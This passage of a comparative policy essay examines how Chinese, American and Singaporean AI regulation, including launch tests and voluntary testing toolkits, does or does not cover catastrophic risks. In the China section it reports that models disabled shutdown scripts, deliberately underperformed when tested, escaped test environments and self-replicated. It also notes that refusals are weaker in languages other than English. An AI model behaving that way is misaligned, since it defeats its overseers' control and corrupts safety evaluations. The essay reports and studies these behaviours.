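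Trump had meanwhile acted alone, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he singled out only Colorado's law, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Legislators replaced the law the following month.

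### Did "equity" cost the safety work its support?

Colorado is the best evidence for the claim. Federal officials attacked the state's AI discrimination law by name, while California's law on frontier models took effect on schedule. If the Colorado law had also covered catastrophic risk, the same attack would probably have hurt its provisions on that risk. The 2024 Republican platform and NIST's revised agreements with scientists also support the claim, since both grouped AI safety with causes that the new administration disliked.

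Another explanation for the difference between Colorado and California is that a costly law with many opponents is easier to weaken, whatever harm it addresses. Colorado's law would have affected thousands of employers, banks and landlords, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies, while California's applies to a handful of developers, several of which already published most of what it requires.

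Evidence from the federal centre is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its core budget did not change when it was renamed in 2025. It kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Trump's Action Plan gave it more to do. No statute protected the centre, so officials could have closed it if they had rejected safety testing because of its association with equity. They seem to have disliked the word "safety" but valued much of the testing.

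The worst damage came a year later, when little of the centre's work still concerned equity and its name and mandate already reflected the administration's priorities. Burns lost his job at least partly because of his former employer. The publishing order accompanied a plan to classify tests of cyber abilities, and the security agencies and the president's advisers made the main decisions. The centre was founded to deal with severe risks, and it lost independence because those risks had become important enough for more powerful people to want control of them. A different framing in 2022 would not obviously have prevented that.

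The compulsory reports on training runs are stronger evidence for the claim. They ended with Biden's order, and no equally general duty has replaced them. Some Republicans and technology companies objected to the reports for separate reasons, including the use of an emergency defence law for routine oversight. Trump might well have revoked the reporting requirement if it had stood alone, but he would have had to defend that as a national security decision. Because the same order contained the equity provisions, he could cancel everything at once and explain it as an end to red tape and left-wing ideas.

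Legal form probably mattered more than framing. An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, and the voluntary agreements that gave the institute access to models were never binding. Statutes have fared better, though Colorado's legislators retreated from theirs and EEOC officials have largely stopped enforcing a law they dislike. Even so, a rejected job applicant can still sue under the Civil Rights Act. If OpenAI withheld a dangerous test result from the federal centre, neither the centre nor the public would have a similar remedy, and Obernolte's bill would not create one.

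## China: do controls on online content carry over to severe risks?

British and American testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In China, a company must satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Officials developed this control to manage what people see online. It protects against a model that could help someone grow a pathogen only if officials look for that ability before they approve a launch.

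### A news app without an editor

By 2016 the most popular news app in China was Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, had launched it in 2012. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not instil values in its users. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts how the Communist Party's main newspaper replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

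Toutiao also had problems with vulgar content, copyright and misleading medical advertisements. But Sheehan thinks the main issue was control over which stories became prominent. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision, but Toutiao used an algorithm to make it.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, were China's first binding rules on AI, although they do not use the term "artificial intelligence". Platforms must intervene by hand in lists of top searches so that the promoted items fit official values. Users can turn off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination.

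In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how two food delivery companies had used algorithms to cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights, and some died. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the public outcry was the reason for a clause on workers' pay and rest. China's early agenda therefore included some of the harms that worried European and American officials, but control of information came first.

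A second set of rules covered synthetic media. Officials had become concerned about deepfakes in 2019, after a face-swapped video went viral and a face-swapping app became popular. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term and described the technology's many commercial uses. Regulators adopted the term and applied the rules to all those uses, including generated text, which Tencent may not have wanted.

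Regulators signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered chatbots, but officials had written them mainly for fake images and audio. In April 2023 the CAC proposed new rules that would have required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, issued that July, was much less strict. Even so, China had a binding rule on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and Britain had no bill.

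### How the internet regulator came to lead

The CAC had existed only since 2014, and its main job was to control online content. In 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. Officials could use the committee's workshops to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for regulation, and the CAC was the obvious body to write the rules.

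The regulator consulted widely, partly because it had limited expertise. Sheehan reports that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and sometimes ask them to draft parts of it. Other ministries then add their concerns and sign the final text. The market regulator, for example, probably contributed the ban on using recommendation algorithms for monopolistic practices.

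The Ministry of Science and Technology could have taken the lead. It set up the national expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 called for humans to keep control of AI. But the ministry mainly deals with research, and the problems that had alarmed the party were news feeds and fake videos. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) doubted that the CAC would keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content.

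Rules that applied from the research stage might have covered dangerous models earlier in their development. The science ministry did help write ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, that apply to research before any product exists. They require extra expert review for some AI projects, including those on systems that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. These rules could cover some frontier research, but the CAC's approval of public services became the main control on language models.

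### From a register to something like a licence

The 2022 rules created the algorithm registry, a government database. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the algorithm within ten working days of launch. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies have to submit. Companies must name each training dataset and its source, say whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment.

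The public sees very little of this. Weibo, a social media company, says in its entry for its "hot search" list that the algorithm adds up the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. An outsider could have guessed that much. Officials receive more information, but they do not appear to see the code.

CAC officials also did not always understand what they received. ByteDance staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to them. Sheehan and Du thought a register was still a reasonable start, because officials can at least use it to see which information they lack and to justify demanding more.

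When chatbots arrived, China's 2023 rules on generative AI kept the existing duty to register, but officials began to withhold acceptance until they considered a model safe enough. This turned a filing system into something close to a licensing system without a new law, which is roughly what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Under the same rules, officials can ask a company to explain its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend a service.

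### The launch tests

In February 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document gives companies a clear standard for the security assessment required under Article 17 of the 2023 rules.

A company may assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the person in charge of legal questions must sign the report. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets these minimum tests:

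| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and other software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of questions it should not answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
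| Refusal of questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company checks the model's answers with human reviewers, keywords and a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories. Each of the three checks needs at least 1,000 questions and has its own 90% pass mark. The last test discourages companies from making a model that refuses anything sensitive. It covers questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

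The question bank covers 31 risks. Eight concern political and public order, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, the largest group. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

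TC260 also told providers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself. In the same sentence it mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But that sentence is in chapter four of the document, and the required assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a company could pass it without testing for any of these dangers.

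The national standard that followed took effect in November 2025 and omits the sentence from its requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark for answers. It gives security some more attention by adding regular checks for hidden backdoors in a model. The agency classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use such standards to judge whether a service may launch.

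### Why the pass marks do not suit weapons

TC260 could easily add questions about pathogens, since companies already have to update their question banks every month, but under the present scoring the results would reveal little. If a company added 20 such questions to a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten helpfully and gave acceptable answers to 95% of the other questions would score about 94% and pass.

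An overall pass rate makes some sense for content control, which aims to reduce how much forbidden material people see. But even one complete answer about a weapon could be too many. The committee could fix this with a separate, much stricter pass mark for weapons questions.

A harder problem is that the tests measure a model's answers, while the danger depends on what it can do. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions may still have the knowledge, and a determined user may get around the refusals. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes specialists who try to get a model to solve real laboratory problems or break into a computer network. A keyword list would not help much with advice on a failed cell culture either, because the same words appear in ordinary research.

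Some existing checks would be more useful. Companies must already filter their training data, and could use the same process to remove hazardous biology. Under the 2024 document, companies were also supposed to act against users who repeatedly entered forbidden requests, for instance three times in a row. A similar rule could help a company notice someone who keeps asking about toxins.

### What happens before a public launch

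The registration and approval processes could be used to control dangerous abilities with few changes. Officials can already use the registry to see who developed a model and which data they used, and companies that build on another developer's model must choose a registered one. Officials can refuse to approve a service until its developer fixes a problem. Companies must also have a process for repeating the assessment after an important update, which is valuable because an update may give a model new abilities.

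However, the 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, test it and use it internally without triggering them. EU law has a related gap for accidents during testing. The gap in China's rules may grow as developers use models to build their successors. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Under the 2023 rules, officials would examine such a model only after much of the risky work was done.

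Power over services offered to the public is also less useful when a company publishes a model's weights, as many leading Chinese developers do. The CAC can suspend a chatbot in China, but it cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded. That may matter little to a content regulator, which is mainly concerned with what Chinese users see, but the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks hardly depends on where the user lives.

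### The warnings become more specific

Chinese officials have written about severe risks for several years. In September 2024, TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected that principle with threats to human survival.

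TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) called for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. The committee described models that had disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The framework classifies these dangers alongside bias, false answers and poisoned training data, so the committee has added catastrophic risks to its existing agenda.

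The framework and the content rules come from overlapping groups of regulators. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided work on the framework and that one of its technical centres took part. The CAC's background in online content therefore did not prevent its officials from recognising loss of control as a danger. But the framework is guidance from a standards committee, and developers are not legally required to follow it.

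In February 2025, Chinese institutions also launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has mainly represented China in international discussions and has no regulatory powers. The British institute lacks such powers too, but it has its own budget and runs its own tests.

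Two announcements in November 2026 went further. The economic planning agency said it would prepare safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable or finished rules in the news coverage. If the standards apply to work inside laboratories, they could close the gap in what the rules cover before a public launch. Officials also promised to speed up AI legislation, though the government had already said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a national AI law.

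In the same month the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise found that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

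| Date | Step on severe risks | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sentence on weapons and self-copying in TC260-003 | Pay attention to the risks, with no test |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing binding |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents from the CAC and other bodies | Improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
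| November 2026 | Plan for life-cycle safety standards | Nothing until officials issue them |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Nothing |

The agent guidelines of May 2026 come closest to imposing a duty on frontier developers. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese companies rarely treat a regulator's guidelines as optional, but these guidelines set no pass mark like those for chatbot answers.

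Courts may add some pressure on companies after harm has occurred. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on software-based generative AI, under which a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to official commentary, greater autonomy raises the care expected of developers and providers. This gives companies a reason to test their agents, but a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack would come too late to prevent it.

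### Who tests for weapons and loss of control?

Regulators still spend much of their effort on familiar problems. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over labels. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that standards officials that November gave deepfakes and model poisoning as examples of generative AI's common risks.

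In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as examples of the problems the benchmark addresses, although it could also have been a chance to test for dangerous abilities. No Chinese regulator has published results from its own tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or escape its developer's control.

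Researchers outside the regulatory agencies have done such work. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that two models with publicly available weights could make working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results from a broader set of tests covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed its warning line for biological and chemical risks.

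Some of these researchers also helped write the launch tests. TC260 lists the Shanghai laboratory as a contributor to the 2024 document, and Pan Xudong and Yang Min of the Fudan team are among the drafters of the 2025 standard. So the drafters had access to people who knew how to test for self-replication, but they did not require such a test.

The research community is also growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of government capacity, because a university team cannot demand access to an unreleased model or stop its launch.

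British and American government testing institutes have published an assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. China's regulator has much more power over Moonshot than either institute does, but the public learned more about the model's cyber risk from the institutes.

### What outsiders cannot observe

Chinese officials may be running tests even though they have published none. Companies' self-assessments and most of their discussions with the CAC are secret. The regulator names the services it has approved but not the ones it has turned down. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether a model failed because it could provide too much information about pathogens or because it gave the wrong answer about a political leader.

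Security agencies may also test models themselves. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That concern gives his ministry good reason to study how well models can hack, but it has little reason to publish the results. Much American testing is now classified too, though senators and former officials have publicly criticized how the government handles it.

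The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a "safety assessment" in an official text may be about accidents, deliberate attacks or threats to the state. Word counts such as Guo and Zhang's cannot show which of these an official meant.

It is also hard to know how independent the testers are. British MPs published a list of ten gaps in their own government's system, but a Chinese researcher who found that officials had approved a dangerous model would have far fewer ways to say so. The *Renwu* article shows that Chinese journalists can influence AI rules, but it was about riders, whom anyone could interview. A reporter would find it much harder to discover that a model had misbehaved inside a company's laboratory.

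### Strong powers, mostly aimed at content

The public evidence suggests that CAC inspectors mostly look for the wrong things if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. Their required tests cover speech, discrimination and privacy in detail but set no threshold for help with weapons or for loss of control. The early framing is a plausible reason. The committee that wrote the tests knew about weapons and self-copying AI in February 2024, but limited the scored questions to 31 risks that concern an internet regulator. British officials likewise kept using an older plan after receiving the right warning from a rehearsal for a coronavirus.

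Officials' workload may also help keep their attention on content. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). A fixed set of questions lets officials process many of them with reasonable effort. They could not have virologists and hackers spend weeks on each one, though only the few most capable models would need that.

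But the government may also have left out stricter tests because it did not want to slow its companies. The final 2023 rules were much less strict than the draft, and leaders wanted China to catch up with the United States. If economic ambition was the main reason, officials whose first concern was industrial accidents rather than news feeds might have made the same choice. The public record makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

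The head-start view is right that, by the time ChatGPT appeared, the CAC had a registry, experience of writing rules for algorithms and a habit of revising them quickly. It added an approval process within about a year. But its basic power over companies came from the political system. The CAC had forced Toutiao out of app stores almost four years before the first AI rules took effect, so a Chinese government with a different first framing could probably still have stopped a launch.

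China could use that power to close part of the gap quickly, without waiting for a national AI law. TC260 could require capability tests for the most advanced models, and the CAC could refuse to approve any that failed. Officials would still need specialists to run or check the tests, but some already work at the institutions that helped write the standards. Covering models before their public launch would be harder, because companies would have to let inspectors examine work that the current rules don't cover.

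## Singapore: does voluntary testing for business trust extend to severe risks?

In China, a company must pass state checks before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Singapore's government has also written tests for AI, and since 2022 has given companies software to run them, but using it is voluntary. So when attention turned to catastrophic risk, Singapore's officials had more practice in testing AI than most. But they had practised on systems such as loan models, and none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Singapore.

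### Trust as a condition of adoption

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in November 2018. Under these principles, a bank that used AI to decide who got a loan should be able to justify any decision that systematically disadvantaged a group, and customers should have a way to ask for a review. One aim was to promote public trust in AI.

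Two months later the Personal Data Protection Commission issued the Model AI Governance Framework for companies in every sector. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) still told Parliament that the framework's purpose was to make AI systems explainable, transparent and fair. It gave algorithmic bias as its example of a risk to monitor.

The commission suggested that companies rate each use of AI by how likely and how severe the harm would be, then decide how closely a person should supervise it. An online shop could let software recommend products on its own, because a bad recommendation does little damage. The method could in principle cover catastrophic risk, since it takes severity into account. But a company normally rates the harm its product might do to its own customers. The shop has no reason to consider whether a stranger could use the same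 model to attack a power station.

### What AI Verify checks

In May 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched AI Verify. Companies could use it to support their claims about responsible AI with evidence. *AI testing and governance framework*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists its three parts as a testing framework, a software toolkit and a report.

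The framework has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. Companies complete process checks on all of them by describing what they have done and giving evidence. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit tracks 85 such checks but has technical tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. For safety, a company documents its precautions, but the software does not test whether they work.

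For a technical test, the company loads the model file and test data into the software, which treats the model as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 200 reliable borrowers from each of two groups. If the model rejects 20 people in one group and 40 in the other, the wrongful rejection rates are 10% and 20%, and the difference is evidence of a problem.

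The company then receives a report that it can show to customers or regulators. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* groups the eleven principles into five areas, and the foundation's *How it works* mentions bar charts for fairness results and pie charts for the criteria a company has met. There is no official pass mark. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes the purpose as verifying a system's "claimed performance", so testing starts from what a company chooses to say about its product.

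### From loan models to chatbots and agents

The original technical tests worked on models that classify images or make predictions from tables of data, but not on chatbots. In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools as open-source software with companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. That October the foundation and IMDA published a draft catalogue of tests for language models. It had a section on extreme risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and models that copy themselves, but the recommended baseline concentrated on properties such as bias, factual accuracy and toxic language. A few months later, China's standards committee similarly mentioned weapons and self-copying but left them out of its required tests.

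In May 2024 the foundation released Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, and officials completed a governance framework for generative AI. The framework covered nine subjects, including incident reporting, independent testing and safety research. TechNode Global reported that by May 2025 IMDA had also extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI and mapped it to the American guidance from NIST.

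Singapore followed with a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users when they are dealing with an agent. This is much closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the 2019 framework. But most of the advice is for organisations that deploy agents, and a developer may lose control of an agent before anyone deploys it.

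### What Moonshot would miss

A company connects Moonshot to its chatbot and chooses "recipes", each of which combines a set of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. According to AI Verify Foundation (2024), Moonshot also offers automated red-teaming, in which software varies its prompts to provoke a bad answer, and produces a standard report at the end. A bank can use the results to estimate how often its customer-service chatbot will give false or offensive answers.

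As with China's launch tests, this kind of sampling is much less reassuring when a single answer could be disastrous. Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts asking for help with a weapon, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the rate is only slightly below 1%, someone who makes 500 similar attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, because 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is more than 99%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which understates the risk because a real attacker learns from each refusal.

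More prompts would give a tighter estimate, and because Moonshot is open-source, specialists could write recipes on virology or hacking, but these tests would still only score a model's answers. To find out whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen, researchers have to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. They also need a realistic computer network, and enough time to watch an agent on it, to find out whether the agent would break out of a test.

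### A trust centre becomes a safety institute

IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, launched the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022 with S$50 million. IMDA's *Trust Tech* describes it as the national centre for research on trust technologies, hosted by Nanyang Technological University. According to the centre, its research included ways to analyse sensitive data without exposing it, digital identity, and methods of evaluating digital products for qualities such as AI fairness.

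The government made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024 (Digital Trust Centre, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). This was conversion, and it required no new statute or organisation. Britain had also converted a young body, but then filled it with specialists from AI laboratories. Singapore relied more on people who already worked on trust and testing, and IMDA, which had launched AI Verify, became the institute's partner. Of the five jurisdictions, Singapore therefore offers the clearest support for the idea that early staff and methods can carry over into later work on AI safety.

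The institute's size is harder to judge. The S$50 million was for trust technologies in general, over several years, and most of it had nothing to do with frontier models. The centre's goal of training 100 researchers in digital trust is not a staff count. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the safety institute's initial subjects as testing, safe design and deployment, content assurance, and governance. These subjects are broad enough to include severe risks but don't give them priority.

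Much of Singapore's best-known work has been with other AI safety institutes. In 2024 it helped lead the first joint tests by the international network of these institutes. It then led a second exercise with Japan, in which testers checked how well two models refused harmful requests in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The concern about language began with serving Asian users properly, but it also matters for severe misuse, because an attacker can switch to the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest.

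A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led the part on cyberattacks. Each took the subject closest to its earlier work, which suggests that Singapore's first framing still influenced what its testers did best.

In April 2025 the government also hosted a meeting of more than 100 participants from universities, companies and governments, including researchers from the United States and China. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The document deals directly with dangerous abilities and loss of control. TechNode Global called it a living document and reported that ministers would use it as the basis for a meeting in Singapore. The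 Consensus did not oblige anyone to fund or carry out the research.

### Agreements without early access

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was a hard test of these arrangements in spring 2026. MDDI told Parliament in May that the government had no access to it and "we cannot test the model ourselves". Officials relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with AI companies to conclude that Mythos was part of a continuum and not a step change.

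In June, IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to look for ways to test frontier models. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the two would develop test methods and study how safely models work in different languages. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but noted that the company offered other developers' models through its cloud service.

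In July, after the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, an MP asked how Singapore would secure access in future. MDDI answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access. The ministry advised using several suppliers and making the most of the models still available, which it thought were good enough for most purposes.

Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October and agreed to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. But Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Singapore would get no priority access to unreleased models. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had led a $30 billion funding round in Anthropic that February. The investment had not brought the state's testers early access, and it gave the state a financial interest in a company whose models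 they assess.

### What Singapore makes compulsory

Singapore is willing to use binding rules in some cases. In July 2026 MDDI told Parliament that the need for regulation depended on how people used a technology, what harm might follow and whether existing measures worked. It added that guidelines might come first, so that regulators could learn from them before deciding on binding rules.

| Subject | Rule or arrangement | Compulsory? |
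|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Licence under a law passed in October 2026 | Yes |
| Computer systems behind essential services | Cybersecurity Act, under which officials can issue directions | Yes |
| Manipulated images of election candidates | Amendment to election advertising law | Yes |
| AI in banks and insurers | MAS guidelines, from October 2027 | No, but supervisors expect compliance |
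| AI agents | Model framework of January 2026 | No |
| Access to frontier models for testing | Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic | No |

Data centres show how a voluntary standard can become law. One aim of the Bill was to prevent disruptions like a 2023 outage that affected banking and cash machines (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*). Operators now need a licence if their centre's main computing load is at least 3 megawatts (CNA, 2026, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*). The government acted after a visible failure, and the operators could not easily move their buildings out of the country.

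The financial rules have developed more slowly, with new guidelines taking effect almost nine years after the 2018 principles. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including systems from outside suppliers. A bank may therefore have to examine a frontier model closely before buying it, but it will mostly look for risks to itself and its customers. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents.

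In July, Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training* that the data protection authority had proposed requiring organisations to notify people when they use personal data to train AI. The requirement would apply at the training stage, where many severe risks begin, but it concerns privacy.

MPs have repeatedly asked when the voluntary rules for agents might become binding. In May, MDDI replied that it would keep monitoring how different sectors used agents and adjust the framework, but it named no condition that would trigger enforceable standards. In August, it referred another MP to its July answer.

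### Framing, size or economic strategy?

Singapore's limited access to unreleased models is due more to its size and location than to how it first framed AI harm. It has about six million people, and the most advanced developers are subject to American or Chinese law. Even if its officials had worried about engineered viruses in 2018, they would have had no power over an AI developer in San Francisco. After meeting several of the companies, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

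Britain also depends on voluntary agreements but gets much better access to models than Singapore does. Britain is bigger and has a closer security relationship with the United States, but its institute also has a record of finding flaws that developers want to fix. Singapore's testers can offer experience with Asian languages and finished business applications, so a developer worried about biological weapons has less reason to share an unreleased model with them. Singapore's first framing of AI harm, as a matter of business trust, may therefore have reduced its access indirectly, through the skills its institute acquired.

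Singapore's size is a weaker excuse for not requiring AI developers to report incidents. On the day Parliament passed the data centre law, the MP Alex Yam asked whether developers had to notify local authorities promptly of incidents. According to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026), the minister of state Tan Kiat How cited no such duty, but said the government "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility and promised to keep reviewing the reporting rules. As in Britain's case, a duty modelled on the EU's or California's would add little to developers' costs, and Anthropic now has a local office where officials could send requests.

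Economic strategy is a better explanation. Tan said in September that Singapore wanted to excel at turning AI's abilities into economic and social value (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A government with that goal will hesitate to burden the companies it wants to attract. But the same goal lay behind the first framing, which treated trust as something businesses needed before they would adopt AI. The focus on trust and the preference for voluntary rules probably have a common cause, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the later reluctance to impose mandatory rules to the framing.

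A government that starts by seeking public trust in AI can also end up imposing mandatory rules. In September Josephine Teo, the digital minister, suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, in which layers of safeguards and standards give people the confidence to use the technology (reported in Lee (2026), *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Airlines are required to meet those standards.

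### Does convening count?

Singapore has tried to make up for its weak bargaining position by working with other countries. At the United Nations that September, its foreign minister called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore's small size and working relations with both Washington and Beijing probably help, since neither has much reason to see a meeting hosted by Singapore as a bid for control.

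A declaration or a well-attended conference adds little to a government's capacity. The joint tests added more, because Singapore's own staff ran parts of them and learned methods they could use again. The Singapore Consensus falls somewhere in between. It may direct researchers towards useful problems, but the government cannot use it to examine a model or stop a release.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's proposal of 28 October was more practical. Under the pilot described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incidents, decide what to share and find a secure way to exchange it. The pilot would cover near misses even where no existing rule requires reporting them. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers,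 but governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models.

Such a pilot would give Singapore information it lacks today, but that information would be only as good as what the other members could collect. If they all relied on users' reports, they might learn a lot about failures in offices and hospitals but very little about what happens inside developers' laboratories. If the EU joined, Singapore might hear of incidents that developers must report by law, provided the confidentiality rules allowed EU officials to share them.

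## How the five systems met the same AI incidents in 2026

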